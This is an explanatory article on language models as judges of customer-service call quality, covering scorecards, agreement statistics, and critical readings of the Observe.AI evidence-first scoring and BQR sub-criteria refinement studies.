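# Language models as judges of customer-service quality: sub-criteria, rationales and reliability

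## How service conversations are scored and how agreement is measured

A contact centre is the department, or the outside firm, that handles a company's calls, chats and emails with customers. Quality assurance (QA) is the checking of those conversations against the company's service standards. Traditionally a reviewer, often a specialist on a QA team, listens to a recording and answers a fixed set of questions about it. The answers add up to a score for the agent, the employee who served the customer. Language models now do a growing share of this work: a judge model receives the transcript of a conversation and answers the same questions. (Software that serves customers directly goes by the name "AI agent". An agent without the prefix is a person.)

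Researchers mostly test a judge model by checking how often it agrees with reviewers. The result therefore depends partly on the reviewers' habits and on which agreement statistic is used.

### What a scorecard holds

A scorecard consists of questions and the points each one carries. *Your Call May Be Recorded for Automatic Quality-Control* (Park, 2008) describes the usual design. Most questions are yes/no, each "yes" earns points, and a threshold on the total separates good calls from bad ones.

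An invented scorecard for a bank's telephone line has a pass mark of 75. A customer rings from abroad because someone has stolen her card. The agent asks for her date of birth and a security word, says "oh no, okay, let me block that for you", blocks the card, and asks whether she needs anything else.

| Question | Points | Reviewer's answer | Earned |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the agent verify the caller's identity? | 50 | Yes | 50 |
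| Was the agent empathetic? | 30 | No | 0 |
| Did the agent offer further help before closing? | 20 | Yes | 20 |
| Total | 100 | | 70 |

The call fails, but a second reviewer who hears sympathy in "oh no" would answer "yes" to the empathy question and give the same call 100. Reviewers are unlikely to disagree about the first row.

Real scorecards are longer and mix these procedural and soft-skill questions. The software vendor Calabrio's list, *About the Auto QM evaluation criteria*, includes both "Did the agent authenticate the caller's identity?" and a question about whether the agent expressed empathy at the right time. It also includes questions about timing, such as whether a hold exceeded a preset two minutes. Many questions allow "N/A" as well as yes and no because they don't apply to every conversation. For example, a question about handling objections doesn't apply if the customer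 raised none.

The soft-skill questions are hard to answer with yes or no. Call Centre Helper's *How to Create a Contact Centre Quality Scorecard* gives the example of "effective questioning skills", where an agent may use one technique well when another would have suited the call better. The guide recommends mixing yes/no boxes with graded scales. Another approach is to break the question into sub-criteria, which are concrete checks that a reviewer or a model can make one at a time. For empathy in the stolen-card call, one check might be whether the agent acknowledged that the customer was stranded.

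### Human review

Reviewers hear only a small share of service conversations. Gartner's *Evaluate 100% of Service Interactions With Auto QA* puts the usual share at 2% to 5% of the conversations that human staff handle, and Mayilvaghanan, Gupta and Kumar (2026) put it at less than 5% in *Counterfactual Fairness Evaluation of LLM-Based Contact Center Agent Quality Assurance System*. Zweig, Siohan and colleagues (2006) put it at a fraction of a percent in *Automated Quality Monitoring in the Call Center with ASR and Maximum Entropy*. They explained that paying someone to listen to a call and score it at least doubles what the call costs.

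Reviewers score only a handful of each agent's calls. In *Decentering Technology in the Datafied Workplace* (Dencik, Brand and Metcalfe, 2026), one worker in Greece reports two evaluations a week. The American call-centre workers surveyed in *Making call center jobs better* (Doellgast and O'Brady, 2020) took an average of 33 calls a day. At that pace, two reviews a week would cover about 1.2% of an agent's calls. If an agent skips the identity check in one call out of ten, there is a 43% chance that none of eight randomly chosen reviews in a month will include a failure. For a colleague who skips it once in a hundred calls, there is an 8% chance that at least one of the eight will.

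Mayilvaghanan and colleagues write that scores directly influence pay and promotion. The worker in Greece said that the two weekly evaluations, combined with productivity statistics, decided whether she got a bonus. Another worker said that in coaching, supervisors call you in and tell you that you haven't been very empathic and should lower your voice.

Many agents don't experience QA scoring as the help that QA departments like to call it. In Doellgast and O'Brady's 2017 survey of about 2,100 unionised workers, around 30% agreed that their employer used monitoring data to develop their skills, while 70% felt the main use was discipline. The question covered electronic monitoring in general, not only QA scores, and the respondents were about 5% of the workforce, so unhappy workers may well be over-represented. Some unions have negotiated limits. According to DeGroote School of Business,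 some managers are not allowed to use performance data to discipline workers, and one agreement forbids keyword searches of calls.

Centres have two standard remedies for inconsistent scoring. In a calibration session, several reviewers score the same conversation and compare results. (In statistics, a "calibrated" judge is instead one whose stated probabilities match how often it is right.) *Calibrate Forms and Evaluations*, from the software vendor NICE, advises customers to consider refining the form when the scores are far apart, which treats the disagreement as a fault in the question rather than the reviewer. That seems right for a question like the one on empathy above. ICMI's *Calibration Chaos* says the sessions too often become a tug-of-war between QA staff and supervisors.

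The other remedy is the dispute, in which an agent contests a score and someone reviews the call again. O'Brady and Doellgast (2021), in *Collective Voice and Worker Well-being*, include a clear appeals process among the things that make performance metrics fair. In their data, workers who found the metrics reasonable also reported less emotional exhaustion. Disputes can also help the QA team. Pereira (2026), a trainer writing in the trade magazine *Contact Center Pipeline*, points out that when several agents dispute the same item, the criterion may be unclear or reviewers may be applying it inconsistently. But both remedies reach only the calls that somebody checks twice, a small part of an already small sample.

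### From recording to score

An automated system can score every call. The centre records the conversation, speech-recognition software turns the audio into text and marks who spoke, the judge model answers the questions, and a program adds up the points. Chats are already text, so they go straight to the judge model.

The input to the judge can be simple. In *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging* (2026), it consists of the transcript, one question per criterion, beginning "Does the call satisfy", and two permitted answers, yes and no. For procedures, the question is instead whether the agent carried out a given step, such as verifying the caller's identity. Some systems also have the model give its evidence and reasoning before it answers.

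Earlier systems used cruder scoring methods. Zweig and colleagues answered 21 of the 31 questions on an IBM help desk's form by searching transcripts for phrases like "thank you for calling", and Park trained a separate statistical classifier for each question on calls that reviewers had already scored. Hand-written rules persisted for years. Roy et al. (2016) used them alongside statistical methods in *QART*, and *A combined approach to the analysis of speech conversations* (2022) wrote them as logical conditions on tagged passages. Language models later made it possible to use the scorecard question more or less as written.

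The judge in this chain works only from the transcript, whatever technology it runs on. IBM's reviewers had to say whether the agent kept an appropriate tone, pitch, volume and pace, and plain text preserves almost none of that. For example, "Oh no, okay" could be kind or bored. Calabrio's list includes "Did the agent avoid talk-overs?", but a transcript that prints one turn after another doesn't show when speakers overlap. Timestamps recover some of the missing information. Park's system used the start time and duration of each word to find silences longer than five seconds.

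Transcripts also contain misheard words. Engineers measure these with the word error rate, which is the number of wrong, missing and extra words divided by the number of words actually spoken. It was about a third in the IBM system of 2006, 26.4% in Park's, and 10% in the transcripts used in *Probing the Depths of Language Models' Contact-Center Knowledge for Quality Assurance* (Ingle, Sachdeva and colleagues, 2024). The conversations in the 2024 study averaged a little over 1,000 words, so even the lowest of these rates leaves about a hundred errors in a typical call. Most will be harmless, but a lost "not" can reverse an answer. The study's speech recogniser was trained on US English dialects, and Ingle and colleagues advise against using the system on other kinds of English. An agent with an unfamiliar accent could get a worse transcript and therefore a worse score.

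Privacy rules also limit what a judge model can check. In the sample transcripts that Ingle and colleagues print, asterisks replace names and phone numbers. A judge model can check whether the agent asked for a name but not whether the answer matched the account, so it can't fully score even the easy question of whether the agent verified the customer's identity. Some questions can't be answered from the conversation at all. Park mentions one about whether the agent documented the customer's information accurately in the service database, which a human reviewer would have to look up.

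### Measuring agreement

Suppose we score 100 calls on one question, "Did the agent verify the caller's identity?" The true answer is "yes" for 90 calls and "no" for 10. In practice, the "true" answer is often a consensus label, the answer that a set majority of reviewers gave. The company cares most about the 10 "no" calls, so "no" is the answer of interest, meaning the rare answer that marks a failure.

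Accuracy is the share of answers that are correct. If the correct answer is "yes" 90% of the time, a judge that always outputs "yes" is 90% accurate but detects no failures.

Precision and recall deal with one answer at a time. For "no", precision is the share of the judge's "no" answers that are correct, and recall is the share of the true "no" cases that the judge finds. Zweig and colleagues used the pair to test a system that ranked calls from worst to best, where a "bad" call was one that reviewers had placed in the bottom fifth. When a reviewer listened only to a small number of calls from the bottom of the ranking, over 60% of them were bad, against 20% for calls picked at random. F1 combines the two measures into one number that is high only if both are high:

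$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}}$$

The judge that always answers "yes" has a precision of 90% and a recall of 100% on "yes", which gives an F1 of about 95%. Its recall on "no" is zero, and its F1 on "no" counts as zero. Macro F1 is the unweighted average of the two F1 scores, about 47%, so the ten failures together count as much as the ninety passes.

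Cohen's kappa gets at the same weakness by subtracting the agreement that chance would produce:

$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e}$$

Here $p_o$ is the observed agreement and $p_e$ is the agreement expected if both sides kept their overall rates of "yes" and "no" but answered without regard to the call. The always-"yes" judge has a "yes" rate of 100% and the true rate is 90%, so $p_e$ = 1.00 × 0.90 + 0 × 0.10 = 0.90. Observed agreement is also 0.90, so kappa is 0. Perfect agreement would give a kappa of 1.

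Now give the same 100 calls to a judge that answers "no" 14 times and is right in 6 of them.

| Measure | Always "yes" | 14 "no" answers, 6 correct |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 90% | 88% |
| Precision on "no" | none to measure | 43% |
| Recall on "no" | 0% | 60% |
| Macro F1 | 47% | 72% |
| Cohen's kappa | 0 | 0.43 |

The second judge is the less accurate of the two, and it's hard to imagine a QA manager who would not prefer it.

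Skew like this occurs in real scoring data. Ingle and colleagues report answer counts for ten sample questions, and the split on "did the agent properly acknowledge customer inquiry?" is 98 yes to 2 no. Park reports that the 2008 system sorted good calls from bad with 72.7% accuracy and calls this very promising, but reviewers had rated 70% of the training calls as good. If the 77 test calls were similar, labeling every call good would have been nearly as accurate. A more convincing result in the same report is that the lowest-scoring fifth of calls contained 2.7 times as many bad calls as a random fifth would.

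Macro F1 can also mislead when researchers pool many questions into one figure. Some questions nearly always get a "yes" and others nearly always a "no", so the pooled answers look balanced even though the answers to each question are not. Nine of the ten sample questions from Ingle and colleagues have counts that add up. On those nine, a judge that gave each question its usual answer without looking at any calls would reach a pooled macro F1 of about 81%, but a kappa of 0 on each question. Without results for the separate questions, a pooled score is therefore weaker evidence than it appears that a judge can tell a good call from a bad one.

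These numbers mean little without a measure of how well human reviewers agree with each other. If two reviewers reach a kappa of only 0.45 on the empathy question, a model with a kappa of 0.43 performs about as well as another reviewer would. On the identity question, 0.43 would be poor. Zweig and colleagues could not make this comparison because no call in their data was scored by two people. Consensus labels solve part of the problem by filtering out individual reviewers' quirks. But if researchers keep only the calls on which a large majority of reviewers agree, the test can be easier than the actual job, because it may exclude cases like the customer with the stolen card and the agent who said "oh no".

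## The 2024 Observe.AI test of evidence-based scoring

Ingle and colleagues work at Observe.AI, a company that sells software to contact centres. In 2024 they tested how well general-purpose language models answer scorecard questions when they have to set out their evidence first, and whether a cheap model can learn the task from an expensive one. The company has an interest in the result because its page *Redefining QA* advertises software that scores human and AI agents by the same standard. The data are proprietary, so outsiders can't rerun the test, but the researchers printed their prompts and some worked examples, so readers can follow a single score from start to finish.

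### From transcript to answer

The judge model receives one question, one transcript and the permitted answers. The prompt tells the model to act as a call-centre QA expert and to first list the relevant points from the conversation (the evidence), then summarise what they show together (the synthesis), and finally give its answer. The evidence and synthesis together form the rationale. The model handles each question separately, so a scorecard of 50 questions requires it to process the same transcript 50 times.

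The order matters because a language model produces text piece by piece, and each piece depends on what came before. The answer can therefore draw on evidence written before it, though it may not, while anything written after the answer can only justify it. Researchers call the evidence-first approach chain-of-thought prompting.

In one of the printed examples, an agent calls a customer about hearing aids on behalf of a company that runs a warranty programme. The customer doesn't catch what the agent said and asks who is calling. The agent names the company and explains again that it runs the warranty programme, but the customer still doesn't understand. The agent then offers to have the customer's hearing-aid provider contact him. He asks for something he could read, the agent agrees, and the call ends.

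The question for this call is whether the agent overcame all the customer's questions and objections, and the reference answer is "no". The evidence is the two moments when the customer said he didn't understand, plus the agent's unsuccessful explanation. The synthesis is that the agent noticed the questions but didn't fully deal with them.

That verdict seems fair, but the evidence leaves out the customer's request for something to read. The agent granted it, which may have been the most useful moment of the call for a man with hearing aids. A more lenient reviewer could have answered "yes" on that basis.

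In a second example from the same warranty company, a customer asks about an appointment. The agent can't reach the provider, leaves a voicemail asking them to get in touch, and gives the customer the phone number when she asks for it. The reference answer is "yes", although both customers end up waiting for their provider to contact them. The different answers are defensible because the second customer seems to have understood what was happening, but a reviewer has to decide how much that counts.

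### Combining the sub-criteria

In another version of the procedure, the judge also receives sub-criteria and lists evidence for each one. A large model writes them once per question, and the judge then reuses them for every call. The large model's instructions are that each sub-criterion should be clear, should not repeat another, and should be possible to check from the conversation alone. For "Did the agent demonstrate active listening?" it produced three:

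- The agent avoided interrupting the customer.
- The agent acknowledged or addressed the customer's concerns.
- The agent's responses were relevant to the customer's actual issue.

Ingle and colleagues did not apply these sub-criteria to the hearing-aid call, but it would probably pass two of the three. Nothing in the transcript looks like an interruption, although a transcript without timings wouldn't show one, so this sub-criterion arguably breaks the rule about being checkable. The agent did respond to the customer's confusion, which probably satisfies the acknowledgement check. Relevance is less clear, because the agent answered the customer's question about who was calling, but in nearly the same words that had just failed to make this clear to him.

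With other sub-criteria for active listening, "no" looks more likely. In their introduction, Ingle and colleagues describe active listening as listening without requiring repetition, understanding the issue and asking appropriate follow-up questions. The hearing-aid agent asked no follow-up questions. Mayilvaghanan and colleagues, who class active listening as a subjective question, describe it partly as confirming understanding, which the agent didn't do either.

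Sub-criteria can also fail to match what the company wanted. *Machine learning-based evaluation of recorded interactions*, a patent text with the same hearing-aid transcript and nearly identical prompts, contains an unintended example. A user asks whether the agent ended the call with a "proper closing", which the user defines as expressing gratitude and using the company's branding. The software compares three candidate plans and picks the most accurate, at 80%. That plan checks for a thank-you and an offer of further help, but not for the branding. This is an illustration, not an experiment, and the design lets a person correct the plan before anyone uses it. But a hurried manager could miss the error and score agents on an offer of help that the user never asked about.

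After finding evidence for each sub-criterion, the judge has to give a single yes or no, but the prompt doesn't explain how to combine the findings, such as when two sub-criteria are met and a third is uncertain. The patent text describes the criteria as conditions that an interaction needs to meet for a "yes", but the prompt printed there omits this requirement.

A fixed rule would have problems of its own. Suppose all three sub-criteria must hold, and the judge assesses each one correctly 95% of the time, independently of the others. The chance that it gets all three right is

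$$0.95^3 \approx 0.86$$

The rule is therefore more likely to fail an agent wrongly than to pass one wrongly. An agent who met every sub-criterion would fail about 14% of calls. An agent who missed exactly one would pass 4.5% of calls, because the judge would have to err on that sub-criterion and get the other two right.

This matters most when real failures are rare. One sample question in the study, about interrupting and active listening, has 97 "yes" answers and 2 "no" answers. The imaginary judge would wrongly fail about 14 of the 97 good calls while catching the two bad ones. A rule requiring only two of the three sub-criteria would pass 99% of the agents who met all three, but it would also usually pass an agent who acknowledged every concern and never interrupted but gave no relevant answer.

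The 95% accuracy figure is hypothetical and probably too high. *Autorubric* (2026) compared two judge models' verdicts on individual criteria for the output of AI research tools and found that they matched only 75% to 83% of the time. Two judges that were each right 95% of the time would agree on at least 90% of criteria, so at least one of these judges was right less than 95% of the time.

Accuracy also varies between criteria. *Rubric Judgments Lack Uncertainty* (2026) argues that tone and helpfulness are inherently harder to judge reliably than, say, a length limit. The errors are also unlikely to be independent. *Mitigating False Credit Propagation* (2026) deals with criteria whose meanings depend on one another. Active listening is an example, because a judge that misunderstands what the customer wanted may get both acknowledgement and relevance wrong. If errors tend to occur in the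 same calls, the chance of getting all three criteria right rises above 86%, though it can't exceed 95%.

Some evidence favours letting the model combine the criteria itself. In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) used a judge model's grades to train another model. They compared a fixed weighted sum of the criteria with a single overall grade from a judge that had seen all of them, and the overall grade gave the best results. In a weighted sum, easy criteria can make up for a critical one that the answer missed, a weakness that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) calls compensation. But *From Structure to Validity* (2026) held the criteria fixed, varied only how they were weighted and added up, and found little consistent gain. The design of the criteria seemed to matter more.

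These studies graded text written by AI, not customer calls. If the results carry over to calls, the missing rule probably lowers accuracy only slightly. It's more of a problem for agents, because two could receive the same three findings but different answers, and neither would have a rule to cite in a dispute.

### The experts and the pairs they disagreed on

To test the judges, Ingle and colleagues paired each of 100 English conversations with 50 yes/no questions, making 5,000 pairs. Seven experts in contact-centre QA answered the questions, following a guideline that, like the prompt, told them to find the evidence, synthesise it and then conclude. The researchers kept a pair only if at least five of the seven experts gave the same answer, which became the consensus label. That left 3,061 pairs, or 61%.

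The authors write that this implies approximately 60% agreement between annotators. But 61% is the share of pairs that cleared a threshold, and it's quite an easy threshold to clear. Seven coins can fall in 128 equally likely ways. In 21 of these exactly five show heads, in 7 exactly six do, and in 1 all seven do. The same goes for tails, so the chance that at least five match is

$$\frac{2 \times (21 + 7 + 1)}{128} \approx 45\%$$

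Seven coin-tossers would have kept about 2,270 of the 5,000 pairs. The experts kept about 800 more than that.

Agreement between raters more often means pairwise agreement, which is how often two experts picked at random give the same answer. The published figures are only enough to calculate a range for this rate. With seven experts and two answers, every rejected pair must have split four to three, which means two random experts agree 43% of the time. Overall pairwise agreement would be 78% if the experts were unanimous on every pair that was kept, and 49% if they split five to two on all of them. Even 78% corresponds to a multi-rater kappa of only about 0.56.

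The experts therefore split four to three on 1,939 of the 5,000 pairs, even though the guideline required them to collect evidence first. This is arguably the study's most important result, but the paper covers it in one sentence.

Some of the disagreement probably comes from the forced choice between yes and no. "Did the agent address any objections raised by the customer?" has no good answer when the customer raised none. The shortest conversation in the test set is eight words long, which seems too short to answer 50 questions about. *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy* (2025) found that forced choices on underspecified questions can also mislead researchers about which judge model is better.

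Leaving out disputed items is an established practice. *Maximizing Signal in Human-Model Preference Alignment* (2025) describes the practice and points out that it assumes each item has a single right answer, which the disagreement obscures. That assumption is reasonable for a question about whether the agent gave the next payment date, but much less so for active listening. *What Majority Labels Hide* (2026) reviews research in which disagreement often reflected real ambiguity and persisted as researchers collected more ratings. If that holds here, most of the rejected pairs would still have been rejected after hiring another seven experts.

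The filter probably flatters the models. Elangovan, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond correlation*, tested Claude 3 Sonnet on a task where five people had judged whether one sentence follows from another. The model's agreement with the human majority depended heavily on how much the people agreed among themselves:

| Agreement among the five people | Share of items | Model matches the majority |
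|---|---|---|
| All five agree | 58% | 89% |
| Four agree | 25% | 78% |
| Fewer than four agree | 16% | 61% |
| All items | 100% | 82% |

Dropping only the most disputed sixth of the items would have raised the model's score from 82% to about 86%. Ingle and colleagues dropped nearly two fifths of their 5,000 pairs. Their models would very likely have scored lower on the full set, but the study reports no results for the rejected pairs, so the difference is unknown.

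The study does not compare the models with human reviewers. In such a comparison, the filter would put the models at a disadvantage. Elangovan and colleagues found that a model can look as good as a person on disputed items, because people agree with each other so little on them, but do much worse than people on clear items. The filtered test consists mostly of clearer items, so the experts might have beaten the models easily.

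Each expert's vote helps decide the consensus label, which inflates that expert's score. Even if all seven experts voted by coin toss, each would match the consensus on an average of 76% of the pairs that survived the filter. Comparing each expert with the other six would be fairer.

### Scores of the eight models

Ingle and colleagues gave eight models the same prompt, without sub-criteria, and compared their answers with the consensus labels. They sorted the models by size, using price as a stand-in where the developer had not disclosed it.

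| Model | Group | Macro F1 (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | Large | 75.48 |
| Llama3-70B | Large | 74.68 |
| GPT-4o | Large | 70.56 |
| GPT-4o-mini | Medium | 72.97 |
| Llama3-8B | Medium | 68.54 |
| Mistral-7B | Medium | 62.96 |
| Phi-3-mini | Small | 62.91 |
| Gemma-2B | Small | 54.17 |

These scores are from 2024 models, and their successors are far more capable. Random guessing would score about 50%, so Gemma-2B's result was close to chance.

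The authors see a strong correlation between model size and performance. The results broadly follow that trend, but GPT-4o-mini beat the much more expensive GPT-4o, and Llama3-8B beat the similarly sized Mistral-7B by more than five points. The authors suspect that settings such as prompt wording may explain the GPT-4o-mini result. If so, a different prompt could reorder several models, and the gap of less than a point between Claude and Llama3-70B means very little.

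A bigger problem with reading 75% as a measure of skill is that the test labels are 56% "yes" overall, but the answers to individual questions are far more lopsided. On the nine sample questions whose counts add up, always giving each question's most common answer earns a pooled macro F1 of about 81%. If those nine are typical of the test, a judge that did this without looking at the calls would beat all eight models. It would need the most common answers in advance, which the models didn't have, so the comparison doesn't show that the models are useless.

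### Teaching a smaller model

Running a large model 50 times on every call is expensive, so Ingle and colleagues tried two ways of transferring Claude's knowledge to Phi-3-mini, the better of the two small models.

The simpler method was to have Claude write sub-criteria for each question and include them in Phi-3-mini's prompt. The other was fine-tuning, which means training an existing model further on examples of the task. The roughly 78,000 examples covered 780 additional questions, with about 100 conversations each, and Claude rather than human reviewers wrote all the rationales and answers. Four fifths of the questions were used for training and the rest for choosing between versions of the model during training.

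The researchers also fine-tuned two reduced versions, one without the sub-criteria and one that wrote a synthesis but no evidence.

| Version of Phi-3-mini | Macro F1 (%) |
|---|---|
| Original model | 62.91 |
| Original model, with sub-criteria | 67.99 |
| Fine-tuned, with sub-criteria, evidence and synthesis | 81.86 |
| Fine-tuned, without sub-criteria | 78.80 |
| Fine-tuned, without evidence | 81.58 |

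Sub-criteria alone added about five points, which brought Phi-3-mini roughly level with Llama3-8B. This improvement takes little work, since Claude writes a few lines of text only once per question. It is consistent with Gunjal and colleagues' finding that written criteria made judge models of every size more accurate at comparing pairs of medical answers, and helped small judges most.

But their criteria were specific to each medical question, and a model they trained using one generic list for all questions did worse. A QA plan is closer to the generic list, since it applies the same sub-criteria to a hearing-aid call and a billing complaint. Tailoring the sub-criteria to each call might improve accuracy, but agents could reasonably object to being scored on different criteria from their colleagues.

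Fine-tuning added almost 14 points more. The sub-criteria still helped afterwards, but less: removing them cost about three points.

The fine-tuned Phi-3-mini also scored higher than Claude, which wrote its training answers, by 81.86% to 75.48%. This doesn't show that the small model is the better judge, because Claude was tested without the sub-criteria it had when writing those answers. The study doesn't report Claude's score with sub-criteria. If they helped Claude as much as they helped the original Phi-3-mini, Claude would score about 80.6%, and the fine-tuned model's lead would shrink to about 1.3 points. They would probably help Claude less, so some of the lead may be real.

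A student model can legitimately outperform its teacher. If Claude makes random errors across tens of thousands of examples, the errors partly cancel out and form no pattern for the student to learn. This doesn't apply to consistent errors, and Elangovan and colleagues note that machine errors tend to be systematic.

Another possible explanation is that the student learned which kinds of question usually get a "yes". The test questions were new to it, but training on hundreds of others could have taught it, for example, that agents nearly always "properly acknowledge" an inquiry. This would raise the pooled score without making the model any better at finding the agent who didn't. Results for each question would help to test this, but the study doesn't report them. *STREAQ* (Sood, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025), a later paper from the same company, reports that small fine-tuned models have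 poor precision on answers of interest, so many of the failures they flag are false alarms.

The small model also had an advantage because the researchers chose its final training settings by its score on the test set, so that score is not fully independent. With only six combinations of learning rate and batch size tried, the boost is probably a point or so at most, too small to explain the model's six-point lead over Claude.

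However, it is large enough to obscure the 0.28-point difference between the fine-tuned versions with and without evidence, which is equivalent to about nine answers out of 3,061. Listing the evidence made practically no difference to the fine-tuned model's accuracy.

### The rationales

Ingle and colleagues recommend keeping the evidence anyway, because they expect it to help people interpret and trust the answers. But they did not grade the rationales, and they leave it to future work to check whether the rationales are faithful, factually consistent and complete. Macro F1 depends only on the final yes or no, so a judge could misquote the customer or overlook the most important sentence in the call without lowering its score.

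They also didn't test a judge that gives no rationale, like the bare yes/no format in *Can Decision Models Replace LLMs in Real-World Contact Center Classification and Judging*. Every version wrote at least a synthesis, so the experiment can't show whether reasoning before answering improved the scores.

In practice, human readers check the rationales. Ingle and colleagues advise letting supervisors discard a model's answer and giving agents a clear way to dispute it. The system in *Machine learning-based evaluation of recorded interactions* shows reviewers the answer, the reasoning and the cited passages, any of which they can correct. The corrections then serve as training data.

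The same patent text proposes calculating the system's accuracy from these reviews, counting an answer as correct if the reviewer leaves it unedited. A hurried reviewer who clicks "submit" without listening to the call would then raise the measured accuracy, and a fluent rationale makes it easier to skip listening.

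## Rewriting the sub-criteria automatically

The three sub-criteria that Claude wrote for active listening are too general, because they would suit almost any company. One company may want agents to show that they are following by saying "I see", while another cares more about whether they propose a fix before the customer asks for one. Sood, Pawar and colleagues make this point in *What Question Did You Answer?* (2026) and add that QA staff struggle to write down their own standard because their expertise lies in "muscle memory". Large models can often guess what a vague criterion implies, but small, cheap ones need it spelled out.

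The researchers, who also work at Observe.AI, propose Backward Question-based Refinement (BQR). A large model analyzes how a small model has misread a scorecard question and rewrites the sub-criteria to prevent the misreading. The small model then scores calls alone, so the company pays for the large model only once per question, about $2 each time.

### How the method works

BQR starts with one scorecard question, a first set of sub-criteria and a collection of calls that experts have already answered "yes" or "no". Half of the calls are for training, a quarter for validation and a quarter for the final test. Each round has five steps:

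1. The small model answers the question for every training call, giving its reasoning before its answer.
2. The large model reads the transcript, the reasoning and the answer, and writes several "backward questions", meaning questions to which the small model's answer would be correct.
3. A program strips out stock phrases, discards the most unusual backward questions and sorts the rest into clusters with similar meanings.
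4. The program scores each cluster by how well the small model did on the calls behind it. The large model condenses up to two of the best clusters and up to two of the worst into one question each, then rewrites the sub-criteria to reinforce the good readings and rule out the bad ones.
5. The small model tries the new sub-criteria on the validation calls. The rounds stop when the score has not improved for a while, and the set with the best validation score goes to the final test.

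In an invented call about a late sofa, the agent says flatly, "I'll ring the warehouse and call you back by four." The scorecard question is whether the agent indicated readiness to help, and the experts answer "yes". The small model answers "no" because the agent never sounded sympathetic. The large model might then write the backward question "Did the agent express sympathy about the delay?", to which "no" is the right answer. The small model has in effect answered this question instead of the one on the scorecard.

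The large model is given only information about which readings went with good scores and which with bad ones, not the experts' answers. With about 95 training calls per question and up to 15 clusters, some of those scores must be based on very few calls.

The readiness question, which Sood and colleagues call "Willing Assist", is one of their own examples. Its original sub-criteria were only 29 words long. The agent had to give the customer confidence of getting the best possible help, and to show empathy if the customer was angry. Many of the backward questions concerned commitment, such as whether the agent outlined next steps or promised to do something personally. The final version has 81 words and five items:

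- The agent's language and tone convey a reassuring commitment to help.
- The agent outlined specific steps.
- The agent personally committed to an action or gave a detailed plan.
- How did the agent first acknowledge the customer's concern?
- Treating the items above as "and" conditions, did the agent express willingness to help?

The second and third items are much easier to check against a transcript than "gives confidence", and the sofa agent would probably pass both. The small model's macro F1 rose from 42.9 to 62.9. But the fourth item is a "how" question, so an agent can neither pass nor fail it, yet the fifth item includes it among the conditions. The rule about angry customers has also disappeared. A QA manager would notice both problems in a minute or two, so one should probably read the new sub-criteria before anyone uses them.

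### Results on twelve questions

Sood and colleagues tested BQR on 12 scorecard questions, using 300 conversations per question from banking, the car trade and healthcare. Five experts answered every question, and they kept the 2,297 question-conversation pairs on which at least four experts agreed. The researchers kept 82% of the pairs for whether the agent used the customer's name, but only 53% for whether the agent sounded natural. The small model was Amazon's Nova Lite and the large one was Nova Pro, which costs about thirteen times as much per token (a word or part of a word).

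They also compared BQR with two general methods for improving a prompt. *Large Language Models as Optimizers* (Yang, Wang and colleagues, 2023) introduces OPRO, in which a language model is given earlier prompts with their scores and writes new ones intended to score higher. *PRESTO* (Chu, Lee and Kim, 2025) searches among "soft prompts", strings of numbers that a second, open model turns into written instructions. Many soft prompts produce the same instruction, so PRESTO tests that instruction once and gives all of them the same score. Both methods find wording that works, but neither examines how the judge misinterpreted the question.

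The table shows macro F1 on the test calls. The second column is an estimate, based on the published label counts, of the score a judge would get by giving every call the question's more common answer.

| Did the agent... | Same answer every time | Nova Lite, original | OPRO | PRESTO | BQR | Nova Pro, original |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| use the customer's name? | 39 | 59.9 | 60.4 | 67.1 | 65.7 | 67.5 |
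| volunteer personal data? | 46 | 45.5 | 46.2 | 50.3 | 45.5 | 81.5 |
| give a positive experience? | 35 | 45.2 | 52.1 | 55.2 | 56.9 | 67.8 |
| show readiness to help? | 42 | 42.9 | 55.3 | 60.4 | 62.9 | 86.6 |
| sound natural? | 46 | 47.9 | 49.1 | 49.8 | 50.0 | 60.3 |
| acknowledge the issue? | 36 | 93.0 | 92.1 | 91.2 | 90.7 | 95.3 |
| announce the disconnection? | 33 | 65.3 | 74.8 | 82.1 | 83.7 | 83.0 |
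| understand the issue? | 44 | 67.1 | 68.4 | 68.7 | 69.3 | 71.1 |
| avoid helping? | 37 | 50.9 | 57.2 | 60.8 | 62.6 | 65.3 |
| gather information? | 37 | 66.7 | 66.7 | 68.4 | 66.7 | 42.9 |
| stay focused on a resolution? | 35 | 59.3 | 72.6 | 84.3 | 87.1 | 82.0 |
| ask the customer to repeat? | 43 | 69.3 | 64.1 | 67.1 | 63.3 | 65.7 |
| Average | 39.5 | 59.4 | 63.3 | 67.1 | 67.0 | 72.4 |

With BQR, Nova Lite improved on eight questions, stayed the same on two and got worse on two. The largest gain was on staying focused, from 59.3 to 87.1. The average rose by 7.6 points, a little over half the gap to Nova Pro.

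BQR beat OPRO on eight questions and PRESTO on seven. But its leads over PRESTO were all under three points, and PRESTO's average was a tenth of a point higher, so accuracy in these results is no reason to prefer BQR to PRESTO. BQR's advantage is that a person can read the backward questions and see what the small model got wrong.

### How far to trust the gains

A quarter of the calls for each question is only about 48, so a single call is worth about two points of accuracy. Suppose that new sub-criteria change 12 of the 48 answers, and that each change is as likely to cause an error as to correct one. The net effect would then have a standard deviation of

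$$\frac{\sqrt{12}}{48} \approx 7\%$$

so a gain or loss of up to about 14 points could easily be luck. The figure of 12 is a guess, because Sood and colleagues don't report how many answers changed. On this estimate only three of the eight gains are clearly real: those for staying focused, showing readiness to help and announcing a disconnection.

Macro F1 is even noisier when one answer is rare. The test set for sounding natural has about 40 calls, of which about six are "yes". A judge that always answered "no" would score 46, and one that also correctly answered "yes" on one of those six would score 61. That single call changes the score by 15 points, while the reported gain on this question was 2.1 points.

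The average gain over all twelve questions is more reliable. Based on how much the individual gains vary, its 95% confidence interval runs from about 1 to 14 points. BQR probably helps, but the size of the benefit is very uncertain.

Many of the gains also started from low scores. On volunteering personal data, showing readiness to help and sounding natural, Nova Lite's original score was within about two points of what it would have scored by always giving the same answer. On giving a positive experience, where the labels split almost evenly, its original score of 45.2 was below the roughly 50 expected from random guessing. After BQR, Nova Lite showed some skill at judging readiness to help, where it had shown no measurable skill before, but it still had little or none on personal data and naturalness.

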